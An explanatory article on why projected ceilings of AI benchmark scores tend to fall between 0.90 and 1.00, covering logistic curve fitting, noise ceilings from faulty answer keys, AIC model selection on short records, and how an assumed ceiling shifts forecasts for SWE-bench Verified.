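# Projected ceilings of AI benchmark scores: why forecasts end between 0.90 and 1.00, and what that shows

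## Benchmark scores, growth curves and three kinds of ceiling

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers compare many AI models' scores on the same tasks and track the best score from year to year. Forecasters extend that record into the future, usually with an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The height at which the curve levels off, called its asymptote, is usually between 0.90 and 1.00 of the maximum score. The asymptote may not be a prediction of how good AI will get, although it looks like one.

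### How a score comes about

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, describe a benchmark as one or more datasets of tasks, plus metrics for measuring performance on them. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, a metric is usually a single number, and the models with the best number are considered the state of the art.

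The most common metric is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions at undergraduate level, in subjects from chemistry to law. A model that answers 87% of them correctly scores 0.87. Coding benchmarks are scored in much the same way, except that a program runs the model's code against a set of tests and records a pass or a fail.

The US standards agency NIST, in its *New Report* (2026), distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy score: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the test samples. The distinction matters most for short tests. A model that scores 0.87 on 100 questions would typically get about three more or three fewer right on another 100 questions of the same kind, through sampling error alone.

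A single score gives no trend, so forecasters track the frontier score, which is the best score any model has achieved up to each date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a frontier point if no earlier model scored higher. It focuses on the frontier because the best model determines what people can automate at a given time, and because new risks are most likely to appear there. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the same running maximum the "frontier envelope". It never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't change it. A lucky high score therefore stays in the record, which makes models look slightly better than they are.

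### The logistic curve

The S-shaped curve that forecasters reach for most often is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the score at time t, and L is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches but does not cross. The midpoint, t0, is the date when the score reaches half of L; progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards. The growth rate, k, sets how steeply the curve climbs, and exp is the exponential function.

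Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a score rises roughly in line with a model's capability, except where the test is far too hard or far too easy for the model. Epoch AI, the research group where most of that team works, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. So even a steady rise in capability produces a curve that flattens at the top, because the test runs out of questions that models fail.

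The table below follows an invented benchmark with an asymptote of 0.95 and a growth rate of about 1.1 a year.

| Years from midpoint | Score | Gain on the year before, in percentage points | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.012 | | |
| −3 | 0.034 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| −2 | 0.095 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0.238 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.475 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| +1 | 0.713 | 23.8 | 1.5 |
| +2 | 0.855 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
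| +3 | 0.916 | 6.1 | 1.07 |
| +4 | 0.938 | 2.2 | 1.02 |

The rows all come from the same curve, but someone who saw only the first three would conclude that the score grows exponentially, nearly tripling every year, while someone who saw only the last two would conclude that progress has almost stopped.

The early rows also give almost no help in finding L. A curve with half the asymptote, 0.475, and a midpoint about seven and a half months earlier has first three scores of 0.011, 0.033 and 0.086, all within one percentage point of the originals. Two years later the lower curve stands at 0.32 and the original at 0.475. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, notes that the early part of any saturating logistic looks very like an exponential, and that until a trend starts to level off it is essentially impossible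 to predict whether or when it will.

Real records also don't have to follow an S-curve. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 best-score-to-date records from computer vision and language processing by shape. Of these, 460 looked like steady growth, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a while and then jumped. A curve fitted during one of those flat spells would have put the asymptote far too low. A plateau may mean that scores have reached the test's ceiling, that the technology has stalled for the moment, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

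The basic formula starts from zero, but random guessing scores above zero on many tests. It earns 0.25 on average on four-option questions and 0.50 on a balanced two-class test. Forecasters can build this guessing floor, g, into the curve as s(t) = g + (L − g) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), which puts the midpoint halfway between g and L. Alternatively, they can rescale the scores before fitting, as (score − g) / (1 − g), so that guessing counts as zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that Epoch AI rescales in this way for its index of model capabilities. Rescaling also changes the ceiling. A raw ceiling of 0.94 on a four-option test becomes 0.92, so two forecasters can quote different asymptotes for the same test and still agree.

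### Three things called a ceiling

Take an invented test of 100 short-answer questions, too open for guessing to earn anything, in which 6 of the answer keys are wrong.

The scale maximum is the highest score that the marking scheme allows. Here it is 1.00, which a model can get only by reproducing all 100 keys, including the 6 wrong ones.

The noise ceiling is the expected score of a perfectly able system, given wrong answer keys, unclear questions and faulty tests. If 6 of 100 questions are faulty and correct answers to them are marked wrong, such a system gets 94 marks, so the noise ceiling is 0.94. If 4 of those 6 questions instead have two equally good answers and the key lists only one, the system would give the listed answer about half the time. The noise ceiling would then rise to 0.96, with single runs scoring from 94 to 98 marks.

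The fitted asymptote is calculated from the scores so far, without any information about the marking scheme or answer key. Suppose that the best scores on a 100-question test in three successive years are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.88. Exactly one logistic curve passes through those points, and it levels off at 0.97. If the third model had answered two fewer questions correctly, the asymptote would be 0.93. With two more correct answers, it would be 1.02, which no model can score. A difference of two questions either way is well within the sampling error of a test this short, but it can move the asymptote from just under the noise ceiling to above the scale maximum. Fits to real scores can also exceed the maximum. Krakauer's curve for the coding benchmark HumanEval levels off at 104%.

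Some forecasters choose the ceiling, L, in advance instead of fitting it. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research whose scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, based on its makers' estimate of the best achievable performance. A ceiling chosen this way is an input to the forecast, and changing it moves the date at which the curve reaches any given score.

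### Estimating the noise ceiling of a real test

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the full benchmark contain errors. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, with faults in 57% of the virology questions checked. Faulty questions had the wrong key, several right answers, no right answer, or references to missing material. Subtracting 6.49% from 1 gives a noise ceiling of roughly 0.935, though the true figure is slightly higher because some of the faulty questions have several right answers.

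Leading models have been close to that level for some time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them above 90% on MMLU, and the developers of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). However, errors in a retired benchmark can persist in later ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, unchanged in later benchmarks built from it.

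Models can score above a noise ceiling only by agreeing with wrong answers in the key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better, which they suspect is due to memorisation. Models can also learn to predict question writers' mistakes. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, written by one of the makers of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, describes a test in which experts answered each other's questions. They matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for slips the experts admitted. The author treats 74% as an "accuracy ceiling" for the full set. Above that, a model gains mostly by getting better at predicting the writers' mistakes.

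GPQA Diamond, the subset generally used, keeps only questions on which both experts gave the question writer's answer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. According to the NYU post, between 74% and 100% of these questions are sound. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the subset in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Either the noise ceiling is near the top of that range, or the model is unusually good at reproducing errors in the answer key. The post's author guessed that few bad questions remained, and the score suggests that guess was right.

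Noise ceilings are estimates, and some rest on very little data. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, puts the "label-noise ceiling" of its test at 97.1%. This is a weighted average of two accuracy rates, 99.3% for the labels on which the study's two sources of evidence agreed (62.3% of the test) and 93.5% for those on which they disagreed (37.7%). Both rates come from one listener's judgments of 197 clips, and three of those judgments later turned out to be wrong.

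Flawed questions and answer keys often explain only part of the gap between top scores and 100%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark scores usually climb and then stall at around 90–95%, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to label noise and move on. By then the benchmark is saturated, meaning that top models score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) argues that saturation often falls short of complete mastery of the task. Vendrow's team cleaned samples from fifteen such benchmarks so that a score of 100% was attainable. Bad questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the fifteen, but on most of the cleaned tests, none of the models available in January 2025 got everything right. Most of the models failed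 a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which asks whether the pen or the coffee ended up full of ink.

A plateau at 0.93 can therefore reflect both wrong answer keys and real failures, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A projected ceiling of 0.95 could come from the test, the curve or a limit of AI. If it comes from the test, correcting the answer keys should raise it. If it comes from the curve, another year of scores may move it a long way. It would start to look like a limit of AI only if it held after the corrections and the new scores, with the best models still failing sound questions year after year.

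## Why fitted ceilings land near 1: MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval

In an April 2026 paper, Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, fitted growth curves to the frontier scores on five benchmarks. The curves levelled off at 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The best GPQA Diamond score had already passed 92% by that month. No model can score 104% on HumanEval, and developers have mostly stopped publishing the MMLU scores that would test the 94% ceiling.

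### Three curves and a rule for choosing between them

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from the developers' own technical reports. The curve fits are a preliminary step in a paper about whether AI models have something like general intelligence. They describe past growth, and Krakauer doesn't use them to forecast.

For each benchmark, Krakauer tried a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, which has the formula

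s(t) = L exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped but asymmetric. Its growth starts to slow at 37% of its asymptote, rather than at half as in the logistic curve, and the rest of the climb takes longer. Krakauer's logistic and Gompertz curves each have four adjustable parameters (normally the three in the formula plus a starting level), compared with two for a straight line.

Curves with more parameters nearly always fit better, so Krakauer chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which charges for complexity:

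AIC = 2p − 2 ln(ℓ)

Here p is the number of parameters, and ℓ is the likelihood, or how probable the observed scores would be if the fitted curve were the true one. Lower values of the criterion are better, and only differences between curves fitted to the same data matter. A curve whose value is d points above the lowest has exp(−d/2) times the support of the best curve, which is 37% for a difference of 2 points and less than 1% for a difference of 10.

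The last three columns of the table give the number of AIC points by which each curve trails the best one for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Frontier points | Chosen curve | Asymptote | Logistic trails by | Gompertz trails by | Line trails by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
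| GSM8K | 10 | Line | none | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MATH | 9 | Line | none | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The straight line was the preferred fit for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A line has no asymptote and eventually runs past 100%, so it can't describe any test score in the long run. It was preferred only because the scores up to 2025 curved too little to justify two more parameters.

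HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% has a similar explanation. Scores were still climbing, which Krakauer labels "no saturation yet", and the fitting procedure did not cap the curve at 100%.

### Four parameters and seven points

On MMLU, the AIC values of 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0 give the logistic curve about 40% of the support, the Gompertz curve 36% and the line 23%. These shares are not far from the third each model would get without any data. The 94% figure comes from the logistic curve alone.

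AIC also penalizes complicated curves too little when data are scarce. Statisticians usually correct for this by adding 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of data points and p now counts the size of the random error as a parameter. With seven data points, as on MMLU, the correction adds 60 to the AIC of a four-parameter curve and 8 to that of a line. With the correction, the line has the lower AIC by 51 points on MMLU, about 9 on HumanEval and about 11 on GPQA Diamond. If p leaves out the error size, the logistic curve stays ahead on GPQA Diamond by 2 points, but the line is still ahead on the other four benchmarks. The correction is only approximate for curved models, but the margins suggest that these records are too short to support four parameters.

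Krakauer calls the paper's statistical conclusions provisional because the sample is small. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is more cautious about what to fit. It fits a two-parameter curve to 12 frontier models, on the grounds that a more complex curve would be more likely to overfit than to predict accurately. Krakauer's MMLU fit uses four parameters on little more than half as many points.

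The choice between the two S-shapes also affects the ceiling, even where their AIC values are nearly equal. For example, the logistic curve through the previous section's three invented scores levels off at 0.97, while a Gompertz curve through the same points levels off at 1.03. On GPQA Diamond, the AIC values of the two shapes differ by 0.1.

Even a forecaster who knew the logistic shape was right would have trouble estimating the asymptote. The next table compares two logistic curves. One has an asymptote of 0.92 and a growth rate of 1.2 a year. The other has an asymptote of 1.00, a growth rate of 1.01 a year, and a midpoint about ten weeks later.

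| Years from the first curve's midpoint | Asymptote 0.92 | Asymptote 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.213 | 0.231 |
| −0.5 | 0.326 | 0.332 |
| 0.0 | 0.460 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.594 | 0.577 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| 1.5 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| 2.0 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| 3.0 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| 4.0 | 0.912 | 0.979 |

Over the first seven rows, the curves differ by at most 1.8 percentage points. On a test of 200 questions, roughly the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard sampling error of a single score in this range is 2.5 to 3.5 points. Seven such scores would favour the right curve over the wrong one by only about two to one on average, even though they cover three years and reach about 0.85. Two years after the last of these scores, the curves are almost 7 points apart.

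The ceiling is hard to estimate because a curve that rises slowly toward a higher ceiling produces nearly the same scores as one that rises quickly toward a lower ceiling. The difference shows only near the top, where the benchmark has few unsolved questions left and will soon stop being useful.

### Routes to a value near 1

The simplest way to get an asymptote of 1 is to assume it, as Pimpale and colleagues did for most of their benchmarks. Their sigmoid, another name for an S-shaped curve, then has only a midpoint and a growth rate left to find, and the logistic formula rearranges into a straight line:

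ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Under this assumption, a benchmark score takes about as long to rise from 0.90 to 0.99 as from 0.50 to 0.90, because the two steps are nearly equal in log-odds (2.4 and 2.2). This simplification is reasonable when there is little data, since two parameters are much easier to estimate than four, but the ceiling of 1 is then assumed rather than estimated from the scores.

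A milder version is to estimate the ceiling within bounds. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve with a starting level y0 and a rise L, and requires that L be no more than 1 − y0, so the top can't exceed 1. This rules out results like Krakauer's 104%. But if the best unbounded fit levels off at 1.04, a bounded fit will often stop at exactly 1.00, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether it came from the data or from the bound.

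Forecasters who use Bayesian methods instead set a prior, which gives weights to the values they consider plausible before they see the data. The fit then shifts weight towards the values that best match the scores. With a prior that runs from 0.90 to 1.00 and a record like the seven scores above, the weights would hardly shift, and the published asymptote would mostly reflect the prior. Readers therefore need to know the prior to interpret a published asymptote.

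People make the same assumption without fitting a curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best score was 72% when the forecasters began. Some forecasters argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and their forecasts were close to the presumed saturation point of about 90%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

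The remaining explanation requires no assumption about the ceiling, and it probably accounts for most of the pattern. Once the best score on a benchmark is 0.90, the ceiling must lie between 0.90 and 1.00, because it can't be lower than a score already achieved or higher than the maximum possible score. A fitted ceiling in that range therefore follows from choosing a benchmark on which models already score that high.

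Fitting a growth curve takes several years of frontier scores, which only older benchmarks have. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set are the two most consistent predictors of saturation. So the benchmarks with enough history to fit are disproportionately those that models have nearly solved. Krakauer's five benchmarks had all passed 90%, the paper's threshold for saturation, by the end of 2025.

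The exact ceiling between 0.90 and 1.00 matters a great deal. An asymptote of 0.92 implies that models will always fail at least 8% of the questions, and one of 0.99 implies at least 1%. The data are least able to determine where in this range the ceiling lies.

### Fits that levelled off lower

Benchmarks with more room left sometimes give lower ceilings, as expected if ceilings near 1 come from benchmarks that are nearly solved. In 2025 an author on an online forum fitted logistic curves and scaled cumulative normal curves to the percentage scores on four rankings of AI models, and all the fits levelled off below 80%.

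The author was trying to estimate the irreducible error rate, the share of tasks that no model could pass because the tasks are broken. Taken literally, the fits put that share above 20% on all four rankings, which the author thought was "clearly way too high". Estimates of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified at the time were between 5% and 10%, though later audits complicate that figure. The author concluded that progress had probably slowed and that this had lowered the fitted ceilings.

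If the length of task a model can handle grows at a steady exponential rate, and the logarithms of a benchmark's task lengths follow a bell curve, the score follows the running total of that bell curve, which is a symmetrical S. If progress slows halfway up, the second half of the S stretches out. A symmetrical curve fitted during the slowdown will then level off at a false ceiling, which scores will pass when progress picks up again. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which the same author discusses, was 81% at the end of 2025.

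Zhang and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that a benchmark has a single ceiling. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score a developer could expect to reach on each benchmark with a given amount of training computation. They defined this attainable score as the level that 98% of models with that amount of computation fall below, and found that a sigmoid in the logarithm of computation described it well. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, the attainable scores were 0.83 on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH, and 0.42 on GPQA.

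These ceilings are for models of a certain size, so they are consistent with a ceiling of 0.92 for the best model of any size. Some also changed over time, though the boundaries for four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, transferred well from one period to the next. Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52.

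A ceiling fitted to the early mathematics scores of small models would have been close to zero. Later models that were no larger reached 0.94 because their developers had learned to train them better. Extrapolating the early scores could not have accounted for that improvement.

### Close fits and poor forecasts

A curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, tested this on simple programs that search for algebraic rules and add the ones they find to a collection. The number of rules could follow a power law, which keeps rising, or a saturating curve, which levels off. In all five long trials of 500 steps each, the saturating curve had the better AIC whenever the fit used at least 200 steps.

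Rovai then fitted both curves to the first 100 steps and compared their predictions for the other 400. The power law predicted better in every trial, and the saturating curve's typical error was 1.8 to 22 times as large. Yet the saturating curve had the better AIC on the first 100 steps in three of the five trials. Rovai attributes its errors to the extra parameter, which placed the levelling-off too early, so the curve under-predicted later growth.

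The saturating curve and the power law each did better on one of two real collections of computer-checked mathematics. For mathlib4, which had grown very fast and was beginning to slow, the saturating curve predicted the number of new files about seven times better than the power law. For the older and steadier mathcomp library, the power law predicted activity about 67 times better.

None of this concerns benchmark scores, and the analogy is limited because a collection of rules can grow indefinitely, while a test score cannot exceed 100%. Benchmark curves do saturate, but Rovai's trials show that AIC, the criterion Krakauer used, can do poorly at estimating where and when a curve will level off from an early stretch of data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example from AI forecasting, in which the next model's result contradicted a levelling-off curve fitted to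 METR's data in early 2026.

The best evidence on the other side is *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), which tracks how AI agents improve while they work on a single task for 12 hours or more. Its curve has a fitted ceiling, S_max:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The researchers averaged the scores over 134 tasks, fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, and used it to predict the scores for the rest of the 12 hours. For all five models, the typical error was under one point on a 100-point scale.

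The forecast succeeded, but under much easier conditions than a benchmark forecaster has. Each curve followed one fixed model, measured frequently, and averaging over many tasks removed most of the noise (the fits got steadily worse with fewer tasks). The forecast also covered less than a doubling of elapsed time. A benchmark record has seven or ten points, each from a different model, and developers change their methods over time.

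*EdgeBench* doesn't show that the fitted ceiling was right, either. The researchers tried three other S-shaped curves, each with its own ceiling, and the fitting errors ranged only from 0.390 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for a line in the logarithm of time. The S-shaped curves clearly fit better than the line, but they fit about equally well. A short-range forecast can be accurate even with the wrong ceiling, because curves with different ceilings haven't separated yet.

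### The fitted values against the scores of 2026

Krakauer's GPQA Diamond fit used data up to December 2025 and levelled off at 92%. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score in April 2026 as 94.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in September.

The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index of model intelligence because models had saturated it. Of Krakauer's asymptotes, the one for GPQA Diamond had the strongest statistical support. Before any small-sample correction, the logistic curve had about 600 times the support of the straight line under AIC. The scores were bending, as the AIC comparison indicated, but the fitted ceiling proved wrong within four months.

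The 94% ceiling for MMLU is harder to judge because there is no late-2026 frontier score to compare it with. The closest substitute is MMMLU, a multilingual version, on which Wu and colleagues report a best score of 92.6% in April 2026. That score is consistent with a ceiling of 94% on the original, but also with a higher one.

The fitted ceiling of 94% is very close to the noise ceiling of about 93.5% implied by Gema and colleagues' recheck of MMLU's answer key. This may not be a coincidence, since errors in the key would make scores level off near there. But the fit can't confirm this, because a straight line describes the same seven points almost as well. The recheck is much better evidence for a ceiling near 94%, since experts read the questions.

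Scores on other tests suggest that there is no general limit on models in the low nineties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench.

Wu and colleagues also collected forecasts from language models. Their main project, CUSP, is a set of 17,429 questions about scientific advances that test whether a model can anticipate results published after its training data end. In a separate part about events that have not happened yet, they gave six models the best scores as of April 2026 and asked them to predict the best scores at three later dates.

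| Benchmark | Best score, April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 | Forecasts for April 2027 | Forecasts for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 95.8–97.5% | 96.2–97.8% |
| MMMLU | 92.6% | 93.3–94.2% | 93.5–95.1% | 94.0–95.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 64–72% | 62–74% |

On GPQA Diamond, the median forecast for October 2026 was 96.1%, within a quarter of a point of Astra's score and much closer than the fitted ceiling of 92%. But the models had an easier task, because they were working from a record of 94.6%, which left only 5.4 points of room for error. Four of the six predicted no gain between April and October 2027, so their forecasts in effect implied ceilings between 96.2% and 97.5%. These ceilings also lie in the only range that the current record leaves open.

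On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions where scores have far more room to rise, the forecasts for October 2027 spanned 12 points. Some were also incoherent. DeepSeek R1 predicted a best score to date of 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, but a best score to date can't fall. If MMMLU's translated questions kept MMLU's wrong answer keys, models could reach the forecast score of 95.8% only by agreeing with some of the mistakes.

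The models predicted dates less accurately than levels. Across the main CUSP questions, all six predicted that advances would happen later than they did, by an average of 5 to 36 months. One question about the future gave them the April 2026 record of 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and asked when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six had predicted.

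## How the assumed ceiling moves a projected date: SWE-bench Verified

Forecasters often use a growth curve to project a date, such as the month when a model will first solve 90% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The assumed ceiling can move that date by a few days or by several years. SWE-bench Verified is a good test case because many people forecast its scores in early 2025. Their forecasts for the end of that year were too high, mostly because of the starting score and growth rate they used, and the assumed ceiling contributed little to the error.

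### From a curve to a date

To find when a logistic curve reaches a threshold q, set the score equal to q and solve for t:

q = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

exp(−k(t − t0)) = (L − q) / q

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(q / (L − q))

As the ceiling L falls towards the threshold q, the gap L − q shrinks to zero and the projected date moves later without limit. It moves slowly, because the date depends on the logarithm of q / (L − q). With k and t0 held fixed, each tenfold cut in the gap adds only 2.3/k years. If L is equal to or below q, the curve never reaches the threshold.

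Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark is 50% at year 0 and 80% at year 1. Two scores can't determine three parameters, so the forecaster picks the ceiling L and works out k and t0 from the scores.

| Assumed ceiling (L) | Growth rate (k) | Midpoint (t0) | Year it reaches 85% | Year it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 0.95 | 1.57 | −0.07 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
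| 0.92 | 1.72 | −0.10 | 1.35 | 2.11 |
| 0.905 | 1.82 | −0.12 | 1.39 | 2.74 |
| 0.90 | 1.86 | −0.12 | 1.41 | never |

All five curves pass through both scores. Lowering the ceiling from 1.00 to 0.905 delays the 90% date by nearly 14 months and the 85% date by only seven weeks. The delay per point grows as the ceiling nears the threshold. Lowering the ceiling from 1.00 to 0.99 delays the 90% date by nine days, while lowering it by the same amount from 0.915 to 0.905 delays that date by six months. Some forecasters use a ceiling above 1, which makes little difference. At 1.04, the 90% date is year 1.51.

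Refitting the curve with a lower ceiling makes it steeper, since it still has to climb from 50% to 80% in a year, and this offsets part of the delay. A forecaster who cut L to 0.905 but kept the old k and t0 would project 90% at year 3.75, from a curve that gives 45% and 72% instead of the known scores of 50% and 80%.

Whether the test tops out at 0.92 or 1.00 is therefore worth arguing about when forecasting the date scores will reach 90%, but not when forecasting the date they will reach 70%.

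### A forecast with the ceiling set at 1

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which they chose as "an arbitrary marker of strong performance". They first fitted a straight line to frontier models' Elo ratings over time, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted a logistic S-curve from Elo rating to benchmark score, with the ceiling set at 1. Because the first step is a straight line, the combined forecast is also a logistic curve in time.

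The forecast put the best agents at 87% in January 2026 and at 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The team got the interval by refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data. Because the ceiling was assumed, the interval doesn't include uncertainty about it.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, made a bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90% with the simple scaffold was January 2028, nearly two years later.

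### The survey for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest collected a larger set of forecasts in a survey of 421 people, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents were junior people in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
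|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The later figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The 0.61 on RE-Bench is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

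On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline, but estimates of the maximum score differ. Pimpale's team used 1.67, Epoch AI calculated 1.82 from the limits for each task given in the survey, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* put it at around 2.0. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects they hadn't thought about a maximum at all. The differences mattered little because the median forecast of 1.1 was well below all three estimates.

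SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high, though the miss was small. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the 146 valid ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of the 130 for Cybench.

### Ceiling, speed and starting score

Some respondents assumed that SWE-bench Verified would level off near 90%. Scores in 2026 showed that this ceiling was too low, but it can't explain why the forecasts were too high, because a lower ceiling lowers the forecast for a given speed of progress. With a higher ceiling, these respondents would probably have overshot by more.

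Another group did. In February 2025, ten forecasters answered the same question on a forecasting site, posted there by a Harvard student group on AI safety. Their combined forecast, in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), was 94.2%, with half of the probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. They evidently didn't believe in a ceiling of 90%, and they missed by 13 points where the survey's median missed by 7. (Twelve forecasters on a separate Metaculus copy of the question said 89.3%.)

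A real ceiling near 81% would also have produced the shortfall. Epoch AI doubted this when it reviewed the survey, and found it "slightly puzzling" that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. The 5–10% of problems thought to be faulty were too few to stop scores at 81%. In Epoch AI's own tests, models had together solved 87% of the problems, so every model still had solvable problems left.

The remaining factor is how fast scores rise. The next table shows when different curves reach 90% if they all start from 62% at the beginning of 2025. One set passes through the 87% that Pimpale's team forecast for January 2026, and the other through the actual 80.9%.

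| Assumed ceiling | 90% date at the forecast speed | 90% date at the actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| 0.95 | April 2026 | January 2027 |
| 0.92 | June 2026 | June 2027 |
| 0.905 | October 2026 | April 2028 |
| 0.90 | never | never |

With a ceiling of 1.00, the slower progress of 2025 delays the projected date by seven months. Lowering the ceiling to 0.92 while keeping the forecast speed delays it by three months. The ceiling has the larger effect only when it is within about one percentage point of the threshold. The two effects also compound, because a slower curve takes longer to cover the flat stretch near the ceiling.

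Part of the apparent error about speed came from an error about the starting score. According to AI Digest, o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts at each problem. The survey's rules counted only single attempts, since a working engineer can't check five answers against the hidden tests. The best eligible score was 55% when the survey opened and 62% by the end of December 2024.

Going from 71.7% to 88% in a year, with a ceiling of 1, is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62% would end the year at 82.5%, less than two points above the result. For a respondent who reasoned this way, the wrong starting score explains 5.5 points of the 7-point error. With a ceiling of 0.90, the same calculation gives 86.5%, because a curve close to its ceiling ends at nearly the same score wherever it began. The starting score then explains only 1.5 points, and the assumed speed of progress has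 to explain the rest.

The survey doesn't show how many respondents fit either description. Epoch AI found that some still started from 55%, because the reference figures changed several weeks after the survey opened. They must have expected very fast progress to reach a figure near 88%.

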